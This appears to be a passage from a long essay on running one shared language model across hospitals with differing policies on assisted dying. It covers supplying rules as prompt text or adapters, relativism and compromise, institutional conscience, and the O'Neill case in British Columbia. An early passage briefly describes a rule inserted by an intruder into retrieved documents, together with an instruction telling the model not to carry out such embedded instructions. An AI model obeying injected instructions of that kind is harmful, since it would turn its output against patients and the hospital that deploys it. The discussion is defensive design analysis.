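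It is still uncertain whether written instructions can reliably override a model's clinical values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), a version of the ValuePrism study, calls steerability an open question and cites evidence that trained objectives are hard to override. The tests of simple rules are more encouraging, but most of those rules concerned ordinary business matters on which a model has no strong leaning. A model may follow a rule about assisted dying less reliably.

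A hospital can test whether the model follows its policy by changing one sentence of the policy text in the prompt. If hospital B's text were changed to permit referrals, the model should start offering them, and its answers about palliative care and tube feeding should stay the same. If its answers about referrals don't change, the model is relying on its training or on the rest of the prompt.

A model that followed every text it was given would also follow a mistyped rule, or one that an intruder had inserted into the document collection. The Japanese hospital's instructions partly address this by telling the model not to carry out instructions found inside documents. But a retrieved policy is also a document containing instructions, so the system has to distinguish approved policies from everything else it retrieves.

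### Text, adapters or both

No study seems to have compared policy texts with private adapters on real hospitals' rules, but the two designs have different weaknesses.

| | Private adapter | Policy text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a rule | Revise the training examples, retrain and retest | Edit the text and retest |
| Inspecting the rule | Read the training examples, since the parameters are unreadable | Read the saved prompt |
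| Typical failure | Learns a rule incompletely or changes unrelated behaviour | Misses a passage or fails to follow it |
| Unwritten judgement | Can learn it from examples | Someone must first put it into words |

Supplying the rules as text is clearly better when the rules change. A Catholic hospital could have replaced the old directives on the day the new ones took effect, though it would still have needed to test the result. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review of AI in liver medicine, recommends checking such systems for missing sources, retrieval errors and inaccurate citations, and checking their version control and their performance after guidelines change.

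When something goes wrong, saved prompts also show which rule the model received, though they don't prove that the rule caused the answer. Showing the rule to staff could also teach them their hospital's policies, which many clinicians barely know.

Giving the model the rules as text seems more reliable than using adapters for conveying what a rule requires. In the Chinese ethics study, a small model that could look up the rules knew them better than one trained on examples. Adapters work better for standards that are hard to write down, such as how to speak to a distressed patient or when further treatment becomes excessive.

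Some unwritten standards can still be written down. Weller and Barkett inferred weights from an organisation's past decisions and put them in the prompt before each new case. A hospital could do the same with its records on intensive care. If the weights showed that patients' language had influenced decisions, the hospital could remove that factor before the model used them. An adapter trained on the same records might learn the pattern without anyone noticing.

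Hospitals could also combine the designs by training the shared model on preference pairs whose prompts include the relevant policy. A's pairs would then no longer contradict B's, because both would train the model to give the answer that the supplied policy requires. Federated averaging handles such differences in inputs much better than differences in values. The hospitals would need to swap policies in some of the examples, so that B's staff also mark A's answer as better when the prompt contains A's policy. Otherwise the model might learn to recognise B's writing style instead of following the policy in the prompt. This approach remains untested with real hospitals.

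Each hospital could then add a private adapter for tone and difficult judgements. The adapter may still bias answers towards an old rule after the hospital changes its policy text. To prevent this, the hospital could train the adapter on several versions of its policy, each paired with the answers it requires. Before using the model, the hospital should give it a policy that contradicts the current one and check that the answers follow the supplied policy.

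## Whether conflicting standards can all be correct

With local rules in its prompt, one model can tell patients at hospital A how to request an assisted death and tell patients at hospital B that the hospital does not provide it. It is a further question whether the model should do both. A tempting argument says yes:

1. Hospitals disagree about assisted dying even after careful reflection.
2. So no standard is correct for all hospitals, and each is correct for the hospital that holds it.
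3. So the shared model should follow each hospital's standard at that hospital.

The premise is partly true. Some differences between hospitals come from expired policies or loose wording, but careful thought does not reliably produce agreement. *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public* (Metselaar, Inguaggiato and Racine, 2024) discusses a survey in which the views of US bioethicists differed from those of clinicians and the public. Bioethicists are less diverse than the public, which may explain some of the gap. The two inferences are much weaker than the premise.

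### From disagreement to relativism

Step 2 is a form of metaethical relativism, the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), philosophers generally agree that relativism doesn't follow directly from moral disagreement, however deep. Two radiologists may study the same scan carefully and disagree about whether it shows a tumour, but they can't both be right. Moral realists, who think the answers to moral questions don't depend on any group's opinion, see moral disagreement similarly. They expect that at least one side has usually made a factual or logical mistake, perhaps because of prejudice or self-interest.

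Relativists reply that the two sides sometimes start from different moral frameworks, that they are equally informed, and that no neutral standard can decide between them. Even if this is true, relativism is not the only possible conclusion. Perhaps nobody knows the answer, or perhaps moral judgements cannot be true or false. Enoch, in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, examines several versions of the argument and concludes that disagreement itself has almost no weight against realism.

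A relativist also has to say which group's standards count, and nothing in the theory picks out the hospital. Hospital B may belong to a church, a country and the medical profession, each with its own view of assisted dying. Its nurses and patients belong to other groups. A relativist also doesn't have to accept every rule a group has written down. If a group's most basic commitments determine what is true for it, B's policy could be wrong by B's own standards. For example, a ban on arranging transfers might conflict with a deeper commitment never to abandon a patient.

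If B is a Catholic hospital, it would reject step 2. Catholic teaching holds that assisted dying is wrong for everyone, not just for Catholics. So a federation that follows B's rule because it is "correct for B" relies on a justification that B thinks is false.

### From relativism to local rules

Even if step 2 is true, step 3 doesn't follow, because it is a claim about how people should treat those they disagree with. In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) calls this kind of claim normative relativism, the view that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people whose morality differs from one's own. If all moral truth is relative, this view can also be true only relative to some groups. A group whose standards require it to spread its values would have no reason to let B keep its rule.

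An extra moral principle could fill the gap. In 1984, David Wong proposed that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify this to them, assuming that the others were rational and well informed. Hospital A could not justify putting a model that offers assisted dying on Hospital B's wards, because its reasons would depend on values that B doesn't share. But this argument relies mostly on Wong's principle, which he took from Immanuel Kant, who was not a relativist. The same principle might count against B, since a patient there could ask B to justify its refusal to offer assisted dying in terms the patient accepts.

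In his later work, Wong argues for "accommodation", which includes learning from opponents, compromising with them and staying on good terms. He bases this on the claim that any adequate morality must help people cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this requirement is universal, so the case for accommodation comes from the part of his theory that isn't relativist.

### Why the hospitals differ

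Whether a model should preserve a difference between hospitals depends partly on what causes it. Some apparent moral conflicts are disagreements about facts. Suppose two hospitals both attempt resuscitation only if the patient has at least a 5% chance of leaving hospital alive. For the same group of frail patients, one estimates the chance at 8% and the other at 2%. The hospitals share a standard, but at least one estimate is wrong. A shared model should learn from the outcomes at both hospitals and use one estimate, since keeping both would preserve a mistake.

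Both numbers could also be right if one hospital has a specialist cardiac team and the other doesn't. *Descriptive relativism* (Wong, 1998) notes that the same values can require different practices under different conditions. In that case the model needs to know about each hospital's equipment and staff, but it doesn't need separate values for each hospital. A realist can accept this local variation.

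Relativism fits better where whole moral outlooks differ. Wong contrasts moralities centred on family and community with those centred on individual rights. One hospital might tell the family about a terminal diagnosis first and let them decide what the patient should hear, while another tells the patient directly. For a relativist, each practice could be right within its own tradition. But the model would have to know which tradition applies to the patient, and it may not be able to tell from the hospital's name.

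Value pluralism holds that there are several real values and no fixed ranking among them. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known defender, gave justice and mercy as an example of values that conflict and have no common measure. Ventilator rationing may be a medical example. White and Lo's guideline gives some weight to how long patients would live after treatment, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance. A pluralist could think that either rule is defensible and that each gives up something important. *Moral pluralism* (Weinstock, 1998) explains that pluralism, unlike relativism, places rational limits on what can count as a value, so not every rule is defensible. A rule that ranked patients by race, for example, would serve no value. Under pluralism, a shared model could follow each hospital's ranking of values within these limits, and it should be able to explain what that ranking sacrifices.

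A realist may doubt that such values lack a ranking, since one rule could be better than another even if it is hard to know which. Pluralists also mean different things when they say that values lack a common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes values that people can rank but not measure in units from values that they can't rank at all. Both kinds are awkward for training on rewards, because a reward assigns a number to every answer.

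*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that when an AI system with several irreducible values has to act, it must weight them implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a human each time. This is a serious problem for a site-blind model, which may apply a weighting that nobody chose. It is less serious for a hospital that publishes its priorities, because the weighting is then explicit and the hospital doesn't have to claim that it is the only correct one.

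Finally, careful people may disagree about a question that has an answer. The Catholic directives now forbid freezing embryos, which many fertility clinics do routinely. The main objection to freezing is that an embryo has the moral status of a child, and that is either true at every hospital or false at every hospital. A realist would conclude that at least one of the two standards is mistaken, though neither side can prove this to the other. On that view, a model that follows both standards is following a mistaken one somewhere. There may be good reasons to build it that way, but the correctness of both standards can't be one of them.

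A federation would have to classify these differences rule by rule. *Against Public‐Facing Religious Bio‐Restrictionism* observes that a person can oppose assisted dying but not abortion, or oppose abortion only after a certain stage of pregnancy. The hospitals may also disagree about how to classify a difference. Hospital A might regard assisted dying as a choice between autonomy and the protection of life, two values with no fixed ranking, while Hospital B believes the question has one right answer.

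### A common morality and its local versions

Several philosophers take a position between relativism and realism, in which human needs limit what a morality can contain but leave room for more than one. In medicine, the best-known account of what moralities share is *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (Beauchamp and Childress, 2026), a textbook first published in 1979. Beauchamp and Childress believe that all morally serious people share certain norms, which they call the common morality. Its principles for medicine are the four that ValuePrism uses: respect for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice.

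People also hold particular moralities, which differ. These turn the general principles into concrete rules (specification) and determine which principle prevails when two conflict (balancing). For example, A and B both accept respect for autonomy, but A takes it to include a right to request an assisted death, while B takes it to include a right to refuse burdensome treatment but no right to help in dying. This suggests an attractive design for a shared model, in which the common morality provides minimum standards for every hospital and each hospital supplies its own specifications.

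H. Tristram Engelhardt, a philosopher of medicine, thought that the shared principles had too little content to settle ethical disagreements. Iltis (2018) sets out his argument in *Engelhardt on the Common Morality in Bioethics*. To apply the principle of justice, people first need to know what justice requires, and their accounts of it are incompatible. John Rawls allowed inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, while Robert Nozick gave priority to property rights. Followers of both favour justice, but they would disagree about a health system that lets rich people buy better care. Iltis concludes that it is "at best trivially true" that people share a common morality.

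She adds that a policy can look neutral when it is not. Some writers appeal to autonomy and better health outcomes to defend letting teenagers make their own decisions about contraception. This argument assumes that a teenager's ability to decide matters more than parental authority, which many religious parents deny. A federation that labelled such a policy part of the common floor would be taking a side.

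Other critics accept a common morality but object to the four principles. Annoni (2026) recounts that Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined "principlism" in 1990 as a criticism, because they thought the principles had replaced both moral theory and particular moral rules. Their complaint also applies to prompts that name only a broad value, such as "respect autonomy".

*Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (Childress and Beauchamp, 2021) answers two more recent challenges. Rosamond Rhodes argues that medical ethics has 16 duties of its own, which do not derive from ordinary morality. Robert Baker denies that a common morality exists and thinks that searching for one limits diversity and obstructs moral change. Childress and Beauchamp reply that both critics misunderstand the theory and that their alternatives have worse problems. Against Rhodes, they point out that physicians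 still have no settled position on Tarasoff, a California case about when therapists must act to protect someone a patient threatens, so professional duties also leave hard cases open.

Engelhardt's objection seems right about conflict cases. We can't use the four principles to choose between A's and B's specifications of autonomy, because each hospital already accepts the principle of autonomy. But the objection doesn't show that a shared minimum standard would have no content. Both hospitals can agree that the assistant must not lie to patients about what the hospital offers, which rules out some answers a badly trained model might give.

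### Agreement between moral strangers

In 1978, Engelhardt wrote a paper for the US commission on research ethics that recommended general moral principles. He later counted it among the "sins of [his] youth". He came to think that people can't use reason to choose between basic moral starting points, so those who don't share one, whom he called moral strangers, can get authority over each other only by permission. On this view, a federation could bind B only to terms that B had accepted when it joined. A and B could keep opposite rules without either having to convince the other.

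The most damaging objection is that applying permission requires moral judgements of exactly the kind that Engelhardt says moral strangers cannot justify to one another. Someone has to decide who may speak for an unconscious patient whose heart stops, whether a confused patient is capable of consenting, and whether parents may refuse treatment for a child. Garrett, in *Cracks in the foundations of Engelhardt's bioethics*, finds a similar tension between Engelhardt's attack on moral content and the ethics he tried to build without it. Unequal power is another difficulty, and *Moral vulnerability among moral strangers* (2024) argues that permission alone leaves vulnerable people exposed. A patient who can reach only hospital B has accepted its terms in a very weak sense.

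Rawls looked for an agreement with more moral content. He asked how a democracy can be stable and just when its citizens hold irreconcilable religious and moral views. As *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* reconstructs the argument, it is unreasonable to expect people to endorse a view that contradicts their own reasonable one. A constitution should therefore rest on principles that each citizen can accept from within their own outlook. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Unlike a truce, it doesn't depend on the balance of power, because each side has its own moral reasons to support it.

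Rawls was writing about constitutions, but his idea also applies to some hospital rules. Suppose a patient at Hospital B has already chosen another provider and asks for a transfer. Hospital A would support helping with the transfer because doing so respects the patient's choice, and Hospital B would support it because an unsafe journey would harm the patient. The two hospitals can give the model the same instruction without agreeing about assisted dying.

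The main difficulty is deciding which views count as reasonable. Iltis reports that the theologian Gilbert Meilaender objected to a footnote in Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. In it, Rawls names three values that bear on abortion and asserts that any reasonable balance of them gives women a qualified right to end a pregnancy. A Catholic hospital that balances them differently would then be unreasonable by definition. If a federation defined "reasonable" this way, it could reach consensus on any conflict case by excluding the hospitals that disagree.

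*Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* raises another criticism, that an overlapping consensus can't secure the lasting moral support that Rawls thought a stable society needs. This matters less for hospitals because a federation of hospitals can survive if a member leaves, which is much harder for a country.

### Views that do not settle the practice

Whether the model should follow local standards depends only partly on whether conflicting standards can all be correct. A realist might think that A's standard has a 60% chance of being correct and B's has a 40% chance. If each hospital has half of the patients, a model that follows A's standard everywhere gives 60% of patients the correct treatment on average, but there is a 40% chance that nobody gets it. A model that follows each hospital's own standard gives exactly half of the patients the correct treatment, whichever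 standard is correct.

Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't settle the matter in favour of local rules, which lower the expected share by ten percentage points. They make sense for a realist who cares enough about avoiding a mistake that affects everyone, or who hopes to learn from seeing both policies in use. A realist may also believe that B's rule is wrong and that B is still entitled to set it, just as a citizen can accept the authority of a law that seems mistaken. (Whether hospitals have that kind of authority over patients needs its own argument.)

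A relativist may want one rule for everyone. The two ventilator guidelines that Wunsch and colleagues compared put mostly different patients in the lowest-priority group. If neighbouring hospitals used different guidelines in a shortage, a patient's chance of getting a ventilator could depend on which hospital the ambulance went to. A relativist whose society values equal treatment could call this unfair by that society's standards and demand a common guideline.

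Metaethics matters more for what the model tells patients about morality. "This hospital does not provide assisted dying" is true at B whichever metaethical theory is correct, but "Assisted dying is right at A and wrong at B" is true only if some form of relativism is true. Patients would also differ in how they react to the second claim. In studies reviewed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people thought that at most one side of a moral dispute could be right, while a significant number thought that more than one could be. People were less likely to think that there is an objective answer about abortion than about robbery.

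The safer course is for the model to state the hospital's rule as a rule and acknowledge that people disagree about it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that AI systems should keep real value conflicts visible instead of agreeing with whatever a user says. Acknowledging disagreement doesn't commit the model to relativism. *Positive Alignment* (2026) holds that AI systems can take pluralism seriously without accepting relativism, but adds that designing a system means making a moral choice when values are fundamentally opposed.

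### Compromise and averages

Under some of the reward formulas, the best answer for three hospitals was "explain and refer", which describes the options and calls the ethics service. The hospitals could also reach the same wording through discussion, but only then would they have accepted it for reasons.

Philosophers disagree about what reasons there can be for moral compromise. May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and Abortion controversy*, argues that the only reasons are pragmatic, such as keeping the peace. Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, replies that when people disagree, principled reasons for compromise can help determine which position is best overall. In a federation, if A compromises only for pragmatic reasons, it could drop "explain and refer" once it contributes enough data to get its way. If A thinks that fairness to B is itself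 a moral reason, it should keep the agreement even then.

People tend to take all-or-nothing positions on assisted dying, but *Splitting the Difference?* (2014) argues that a principled compromise is possible under certain conditions, and that these conditions hold. *The nature and limits of moral compromise* finds that bargaining models work poorly for people with firm moral beliefs, and defends "separation compromises" as one alternative. An agreement that each hospital keeps its own rule on its own premises, and that both cooperate on transfers, could be such a compromise.

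Standards can be averaged without either hospital accepting the result. If Hospital A wants the model to name a willing physician and Hospital B wants it never to do so, the average is a model that names one in half of its answers, which neither hospital has a reason to want. *Ethics as Compromise* uses King Solomon's proposal to cut a disputed baby in two to make a similar point, and denies that balancing incommensurable things merely to reach agreement is an ethical compromise. Averages can work for some thresholds. If one hospital wants a committee to review requests within two days and another within four, both might accept three. Their acceptance, rather than the averaging, would justify the three-day limit.

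A reasoned compromise should change only when the reasons or the circumstances do, but an average can change just because one hospital reports a stronger preference. To help tell them apart, a federation could ask each hospital to write down why it accepts the agreed answer and what it gave up.

That record would also help prevent a misunderstanding. Bioethicists who defend compromise positions are often viewed with suspicion, and Devolder and Douglas's *The Epistemic Costs of Compromise in Bioethics* locates the problem in how defending such positions affects people's knowledge. A patient who reads a compromise answer may similarly mistake it for a considered view of what is right, when no hospital holds that view. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models can produce polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains, and can use safe abstractions to avoid deciding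 whose interests must yield. The assistant should therefore present the answer as a policy that the hospitals agreed on.

Even a unanimous agreement could be wrong. *The Moral Authority of Consensus* quotes the view that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral authority in medicine. For instance, every hospital might agree to leave assisted dying out of the model's answers to avoid trouble, but a dying patient at A who wanted to request an assessment would have had no part in that agreement.

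## When a hospital's standard may bind its patients

Patients at hospital B did not agree to its ban on assisted dying. Some arrived by ambulance, and others chose B because it was close or had a good cancer ward. Even if the model follows B's rule in every answer, B still has to justify applying that rule to patients who reject it. The usual justification is institutional conscience, the idea that a hospital, like a person, may refuse to take part in what it believes is seriously wrong.

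### The argument for institutional conscience

The argument runs as follows:

1. A hospital can have a moral identity, meaning a mission and commitments that last while its staff come and go.
2. That identity deserves respect.
3. Taking part in an act that the hospital considers gravely wrong would violate that identity.
4. So the hospital may refuse to take part, unless its refusal does too much harm.

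Defenders disagree about how literally to take the first premise. Daniel Sulmasy, an American physician and philosopher, holds that hospitals have consciences because they profess moral commitments and judge whether a proposed action would break them. Mark Wicclair, a bioethicist, is reluctant to call this a conscience, but he thinks a hospital's mission can give it an identity and an integrity worth protecting. He weighs that claim against patients' interests.

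Both versions protect only some of a hospital's rules. They cover B's ban if it expresses B's mission, but not a rule that resuscitation decisions lapse at discharge if that rule remains only because nobody has revised it. Before a federation preserves a local rule out of respect for conscience, it can reasonably ask the hospital which commitment the rule expresses.

Supporters of the second premise point to what such hospitals contribute. An essay in the Canadian magazine Broadview argues that conscience in hospital care also means affirming positive values, such as compassion without discrimination and responsible use of resources. Some patients may value the refusal itself. *BC MAiD Transfers Lawsuit Ignores Need for MAiD-free Spaces in Canada* (2026), a statement from the Christian think tank Cardus, argues that places without medical assistance in dying (MAiD, the Canadian term for assisted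 dying) help maintain trust in the health system. A disabled patient who fears that someone will suggest an assisted death might feel safer at B than at A.

The third premise causes the most trouble in practice, because "taking part" is vague. It could mean giving the lethal drug, lending a room to an outside doctor, naming that doctor, or just telling a patient what the law allows.

### Objections to the argument

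One objection is that institutions lack consciences, since a hospital can't feel guilt and the people in it disagree. At St. Paul's Hospital in Vancouver, the ban on assisted dying comes from the archbishop's judgement that the practice is morally wrong, according to Narcity's *B.C. challenge to Catholic hospital's 'traumatic' denial of MAID enters closing phase* (2026). Jyothi Jayaraman, a palliative care doctor, testified that she resigned rather than authorise transfers for assisted dying, as CBC's *Vancouver palliative care doctor tells court she resigned* (2026) reported. Treating the archbishop's view as the hospital's conscience would exclude hers.

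Defenders of the hospital's claim can reply that every organisation makes decisions that some members oppose, and that a hospital bound to reflect every employee's views could have no mission. That seems right. But if the hospital itself cannot suffer, overriding its rule harms only the founders, staff and patients who care about the rule. Their loss may be serious, but it doesn't automatically outweigh the harm to a patient who rejects the rule.

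Public funding raises a different problem. Policy Options' *B.C. Ministry of Health pledges to build a corridor of sin* objects that Catholic values determine which services St. Paul's offers, even though most of its funding is public. Some taxpayers therefore help fund a hospital that refuses services they want. But governments fund many organisations with their own outlook. Funding gives a government good reason to attach conditions, but it doesn't determine which conditions are fair, and British Columbia chose to let religious hospitals opt out.

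The objection that a hospital may have a local monopoly is harder to answer. In a city, B's refusal may only mean a short journey for the patient. But if B is the only hospital for hundreds of kilometres and the patient is too frail to travel, the refusal rules out an assisted death, and it is false to reply that patients can go elsewhere. HeadTopics' *B.C. Court of Appeal to Hear MAID Exemption Appeal* reports that Dying With Dignity Canada, which campaigns for access to assisted dying, counts 129 Catholic hospitals in Canada and says most of them refuse to allow it. That count doesn't separate out the hospitals with no alternative nearby, which matter most here.

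Even where there is an alternative, the move can harm the patient. A recent Canadian case turned largely on this harm.

### Sam O'Neill's transfer

Sam O'Neill, a Vancouver marathon runner, fell ill with cervical cancer in 2022 and spent much of the following year in and out of St. Paul's, a hospital owned by Providence Health Care, the Catholic organisation whose transfer policy was mentioned earlier. *Why an Ontario couple is leading MAID lawsuit before B.C. Supreme Court* (Global News, 2026) reports that O'Neill qualified for an assisted death in early 2023 and wanted it as an option in case things got worse. In March she hurt herself while unpacking after a move, and an ambulance took her back to St. Paul's, where staff spent weeks trying to control her pain. Her father remembers a palliative care doctor saying she was already on the highest safe dose. After two painful procedures in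 early April, she decided to go ahead with the assisted death.

She had to leave St. Paul's to do it. On April 4, 2023, staff sedated her, and an ambulance took her to St. John's Hospice. Global News' *Religious hospitals can refuse patient health care, B.C. Supreme Court rules* reports that the trip took 25 minutes. Her father rode with her. *The Court's Decision Describes Jim and Gaye O'Neills' Experience as Insufficient* (MAiD in Canada, 2026) recounts that he described her as "writhing and moaning in pain" and said he helped the nurse move the IV bag so that the nurse could give more medication. She never regained consciousness, and she died at 34.

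Her mother, Gaye O'Neill, testified that the hospital's doctors and nurses were "wonderful" and respected her daughter's choices, including the choice of an assisted death. But she described the transfer as "very, very quick". The Catholic Register's *Mother praises daughter's care at St. Paul's, describes 'very quick' MAiD transfer* (2026) adds that relatives had to move medical equipment blocking the way into the room where her daughter would die.

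In 2024 Gaye O'Neill, Jayaraman and Dying With Dignity Canada sued the province, the regional health authority (Vancouver Coastal Health) and Providence. They relied on the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects individual rights. According to Libnanews' *Canada : l'exemption sur l'aide à mourir maintenue*, they wanted outside teams to be able to come in and provide assisted dying. They did not ask for Catholic staff to provide it.

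### The arguments in court

The plaintiffs argued that the province was breaching its duty of religious neutrality by preferring religion over non-religion. Narcity reported that their lawyer called the transfer a "coercive burden" because patients at secular hospitals did not face the same medically unnecessary risk. Outside court, Gaye O'Neill said her daughter had no way of knowing, when the ambulance took her to St. Paul's, that the archbishop's beliefs would affect her care. The plaintiffs also claimed that the policy violated the freedom of conscience of doctors who want to provide assisted dying.

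Providence replied that public money does not make a Catholic hospital part of the government. Its lawyer, Geoffrey Cowper, asked the court to recognise an "institutional right" to freedom of religion, according to Narcity's *Public funds don't make Catholic hospitals 'government actors'* (2026). He argued that an assisted death in a Catholic hospital would be "scandalous" and that the court had to balance harms to patients against the rights of religious institutions. The province's lawyer called assisted dying a "red line" for Providence and warned that an abrupt ruling might disrupt care.

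The case mattered to more than one hospital. The BC Humanist Association's *Religious hospitals can refuse healthcare, BC Supreme Court rules* explains that a 1995 agreement with the province lets religious facilities decline procedures that they judge contrary to their "spiritual nature". The Evangelical Fellowship of Canada's *O'Neill v. His Majesty the King* (2026) reports that 44 facilities from 12 religious groups, including Baptists, Mennonites and the Salvation Army, have such an agreement.

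The "red line" is hard to reconcile with the Broadview defence of religious hospitals, according to which they don't exist in order to refuse certain services. If the refusal follows from the mission but isn't central to it, letting an outside team use one room might leave most of the mission intact. Providence evidently disagrees. The general argument for institutional conscience can't settle this, because it doesn't establish whether a hospital that lends a room is taking part in the service.

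### A unit next door

In January 2025, before the trial, Vancouver Coastal Health opened a unit called Shoreline next to St. Paul's, with access from an indoor corridor. The health authority runs the unit and coordinates the transfers, and patients can usually get there without an ambulance. Libnanews reports that since then, every St. Paul's patient who qualified for an assisted death has received it at Shoreline.

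This removes much of the burden, though not all of it, without requiring Providence to provide or host the act. Before the unit opened, Daphne Gilbert of Dying With Dignity Canada pointed out that O'Neill would still have needed to go there on a stretcher, which would have hurt her. Western Standard's *Dying with Dignity launches legal challenge against religious facilities' rights to refuse* also reports the family's complaint that the province had promised such a space at only one of Providence's facilities. In a small town, a second unit beside the hospital may be impractical.

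### What the court decided and left open

On November 27, 2026, the Supreme Court of British Columbia dismissed the whole case. Despite its name, this is the province's trial court, with two levels of appeal above it. Chief Justice Ronald Skolrood found no violation of doctors' freedom of conscience, patients' freedom of conscience and religion, or patients' rights to life, liberty and security of the person. *The O'Neill Decision is in* (MAiD in Canada, Carlson and Magennis, 2026) reported that the court did not order Providence to admit outside providers.

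Skolrood distinguished the case from *Carter*, the 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the criminal ban on assisted dying. That ban prevented access, whereas the policies here determine where patients receive the service. He noted that all four patients whose cases the court examined had received an assisted death on the day they decided to have one or soon after. HeadTopics' *B.C. Supreme Court upholds policy allowing religious hospitals to refuse MAID* reports that he described the plaintiffs' position as a claim to assisted dying at the time and place of the patient's choice, which he thought went well beyond established Charter rights.

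He held that letting hospitals follow their religious beliefs "does not amount to state sponsorship of those beliefs", as quoted in The Dialog's *Canadian courts uphold Quebec religious symbol ban*. He also held that the policy did not oblige patients to adopt Catholic beliefs, and that freedom of conscience did not entitle the doctors to provide assisted dying in whichever institution they chose.

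The findings on harm are the most contested. Skolrood concluded that transfers are routine in the province, that staff manage the risks, and that transfers for assisted dying are no riskier than others. He found that the relatives' evidence, much of it their "impressions" of what patients were going through, could not prove the alleged harms. A lack of proof doesn't show that O'Neill's journey was painless, and she never woke up after the sedation.

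*All Medical Transfers Are Not the Same* (MAiD in Canada, Magennis and Carlson, 2026), a critique of the ruling, grants that hospitals routinely transfer patients and usually do it well. It objects that this shows only that staff can move a patient, not that they should. When a hospital lacks expensive equipment, a transfer gets the patient something the first hospital cannot supply. O'Neill's transfer was necessary only because of the hospital's beliefs, since an outside team could have come to her room. This is probably the best argument against the policy, but it is an ethical argument, and the court had to decide a constitutional question.

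The BC Humanist Association notes that Skolrood declined to decide whether Providence has its own right to religious freedom. He also didn't decide whether the Charter applies to Providence's own policy, because the claims failed either way. O'Neill knew about assisted dying, outside assessors could see patients at St. Paul's, and another facility in the same city would take her. The ruling therefore gives little guidance about a hospital that hides the option or whose patients have nowhere else to go.

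The plaintiffs appealed on December 3, 2026, and HeadTopics reports that the Court of Appeal should hear the case in the fall of 2027.

### Performing, facilitating, referring and informing

A hospital can be involved in an act to different degrees:

- **Performing** is carrying out the act, for example by giving the lethal drug.
- **Facilitating** is making it easier, for example by lending a room, booking an assessment or arranging transport.
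- **Referring** is directing the patient to someone who will do it.
- **Informing** is telling the patient that the option exists, what it involves and whether the hospital offers it.

A language model can't perform an assisted death, but it can facilitate one if the hospital connects it to a booking system. It can refer or inform patients with words alone. A model that names a willing doctor has made a referral, so the hospital's rule applies directly to what the model writes.

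Catholic moral theology distinguishes formal cooperation, which means sharing the wrongdoer's intention, from material cooperation, which means contributing without sharing it. Catholics may never cooperate formally, but material cooperation can be acceptable if the contribution is remote enough and the reason serious enough. This helps explain why the bishops' directives forbid referral but allow help with a transfer once the patient has chosen a provider. Staff can help with the transfer while intending only that the patient travels safely.

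Hospital B forbids both assisted dying and referral for it. The four answers below are ones a model at B could give a patient who asks about end-of-life options.

| The model's answer | Effect on the patient | Can conscience justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to book an assessment | Has to arrange it through someone else | Yes, if someone else can |
| Says that B does not provide assisted dying | Knows B's position | Yes |
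| Lists the other options and leaves assisted dying out | May conclude that it is illegal or that they don't qualify | No |
| Says that palliative care always controls pain | Holds a false medical belief | No |

Under the first two answers, B takes no part in the act. The last two also change what the patient believes in order to change what the patient does. The argument for institutional conscience supports a hospital's right to refuse to take part in an act, but not authority over the patient's beliefs. A patient with a false belief also can't look for the option elsewhere. The last answer is dangerous for patients like O'Neill, whose pain persisted at the highest safe dose.

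An answer can leave something out without being deceptive. A patient who asks about meal times does not need to hear about assisted dying, and one who has said that the subject is distressing may not want to. An omission misleads when the patient would reasonably take the answer to be complete. "What are my options here?" is a borderline case because "here" could limit the question to what B offers, but a patient who hears only B's options will probably not realise that there are others.

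Some patients who are informed will go on to have an assisted death they would not otherwise have had, so B might object that informing them is also a form of taking part. But almost any accurate account of the law will lead some people to do things they would not otherwise have done, and the patient still decides whether to act on the information. A patient might also use it to choose a hospital for the next admission, or discuss it with family and then decide against an assisted death.

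### Where refusal must stop

People who accept some right to refuse disagree about where it ends. From the least demanding to the most demanding for the hospital, the main positions are:

1. *The Catholic directives*: no performing and no referral, but help with a safe transfer to a provider the patient has already found.
2. *British Columbia's medical regulator*: an objecting physician need not make a formal referral, but must give enough information and assistance for an informed choice.
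3. *Ontario's medical regulator*: an objecting physician must make an "effective referral" to someone who is willing and available. The province's Court of Appeal upheld this requirement in 2019.
4. *The plaintiffs in O'Neill*: the hospital's staff may refuse, but the hospital must let outside providers in.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further and argues that people whose values make them unwilling to offer legal, beneficial care should not be doctors. On that view, conscience is no reason for a hospital to refuse such care either.

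The rules for physicians do not fully apply to a model. Requiring physicians to make a referral can force them to act against their convictions. A model can give a patient a telephone number without involving a nurse or doctor, which removes one of the main reasons for accommodating individual staff. The hospital's own claim remains, and it may be stronger than usual because patients will assume the bedside assistant speaks for the hospital.

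A model also makes a refusal more uniform. Staff at a hospital that discourages talk of assisted dying might still answer a patient's direct question, because they interpret the rule generously or disagree with it. A model that reliably follows the rule would omit the subject with every patient. High compliance is otherwise the aim, but it would increase the harm done by a bad rule.

Refusal should therefore not include withholding information that a patient asks for. Referral is a harder question. When patients can easily find a provider, as they can when a health authority coordinates transfers from the hospital, it matters little whether the model names one. But a patient who is dying, alone and too weak to make phone calls may be unable to use the information without a referral. B's refusal to refer then comes close to preventing the act, and the case for position 3 is much stronger.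 An outside service that contacts patients at their request would help them without requiring B to pick a provider.

### When hospital, clinician and patient differ

Different parties' values should govern different parts of an answer, and no party's values should determine the facts. Roughly, a patient's values should determine which treatment the patient accepts, a clinician's what that clinician personally takes part in, and the hospital's what it provides in its own name.

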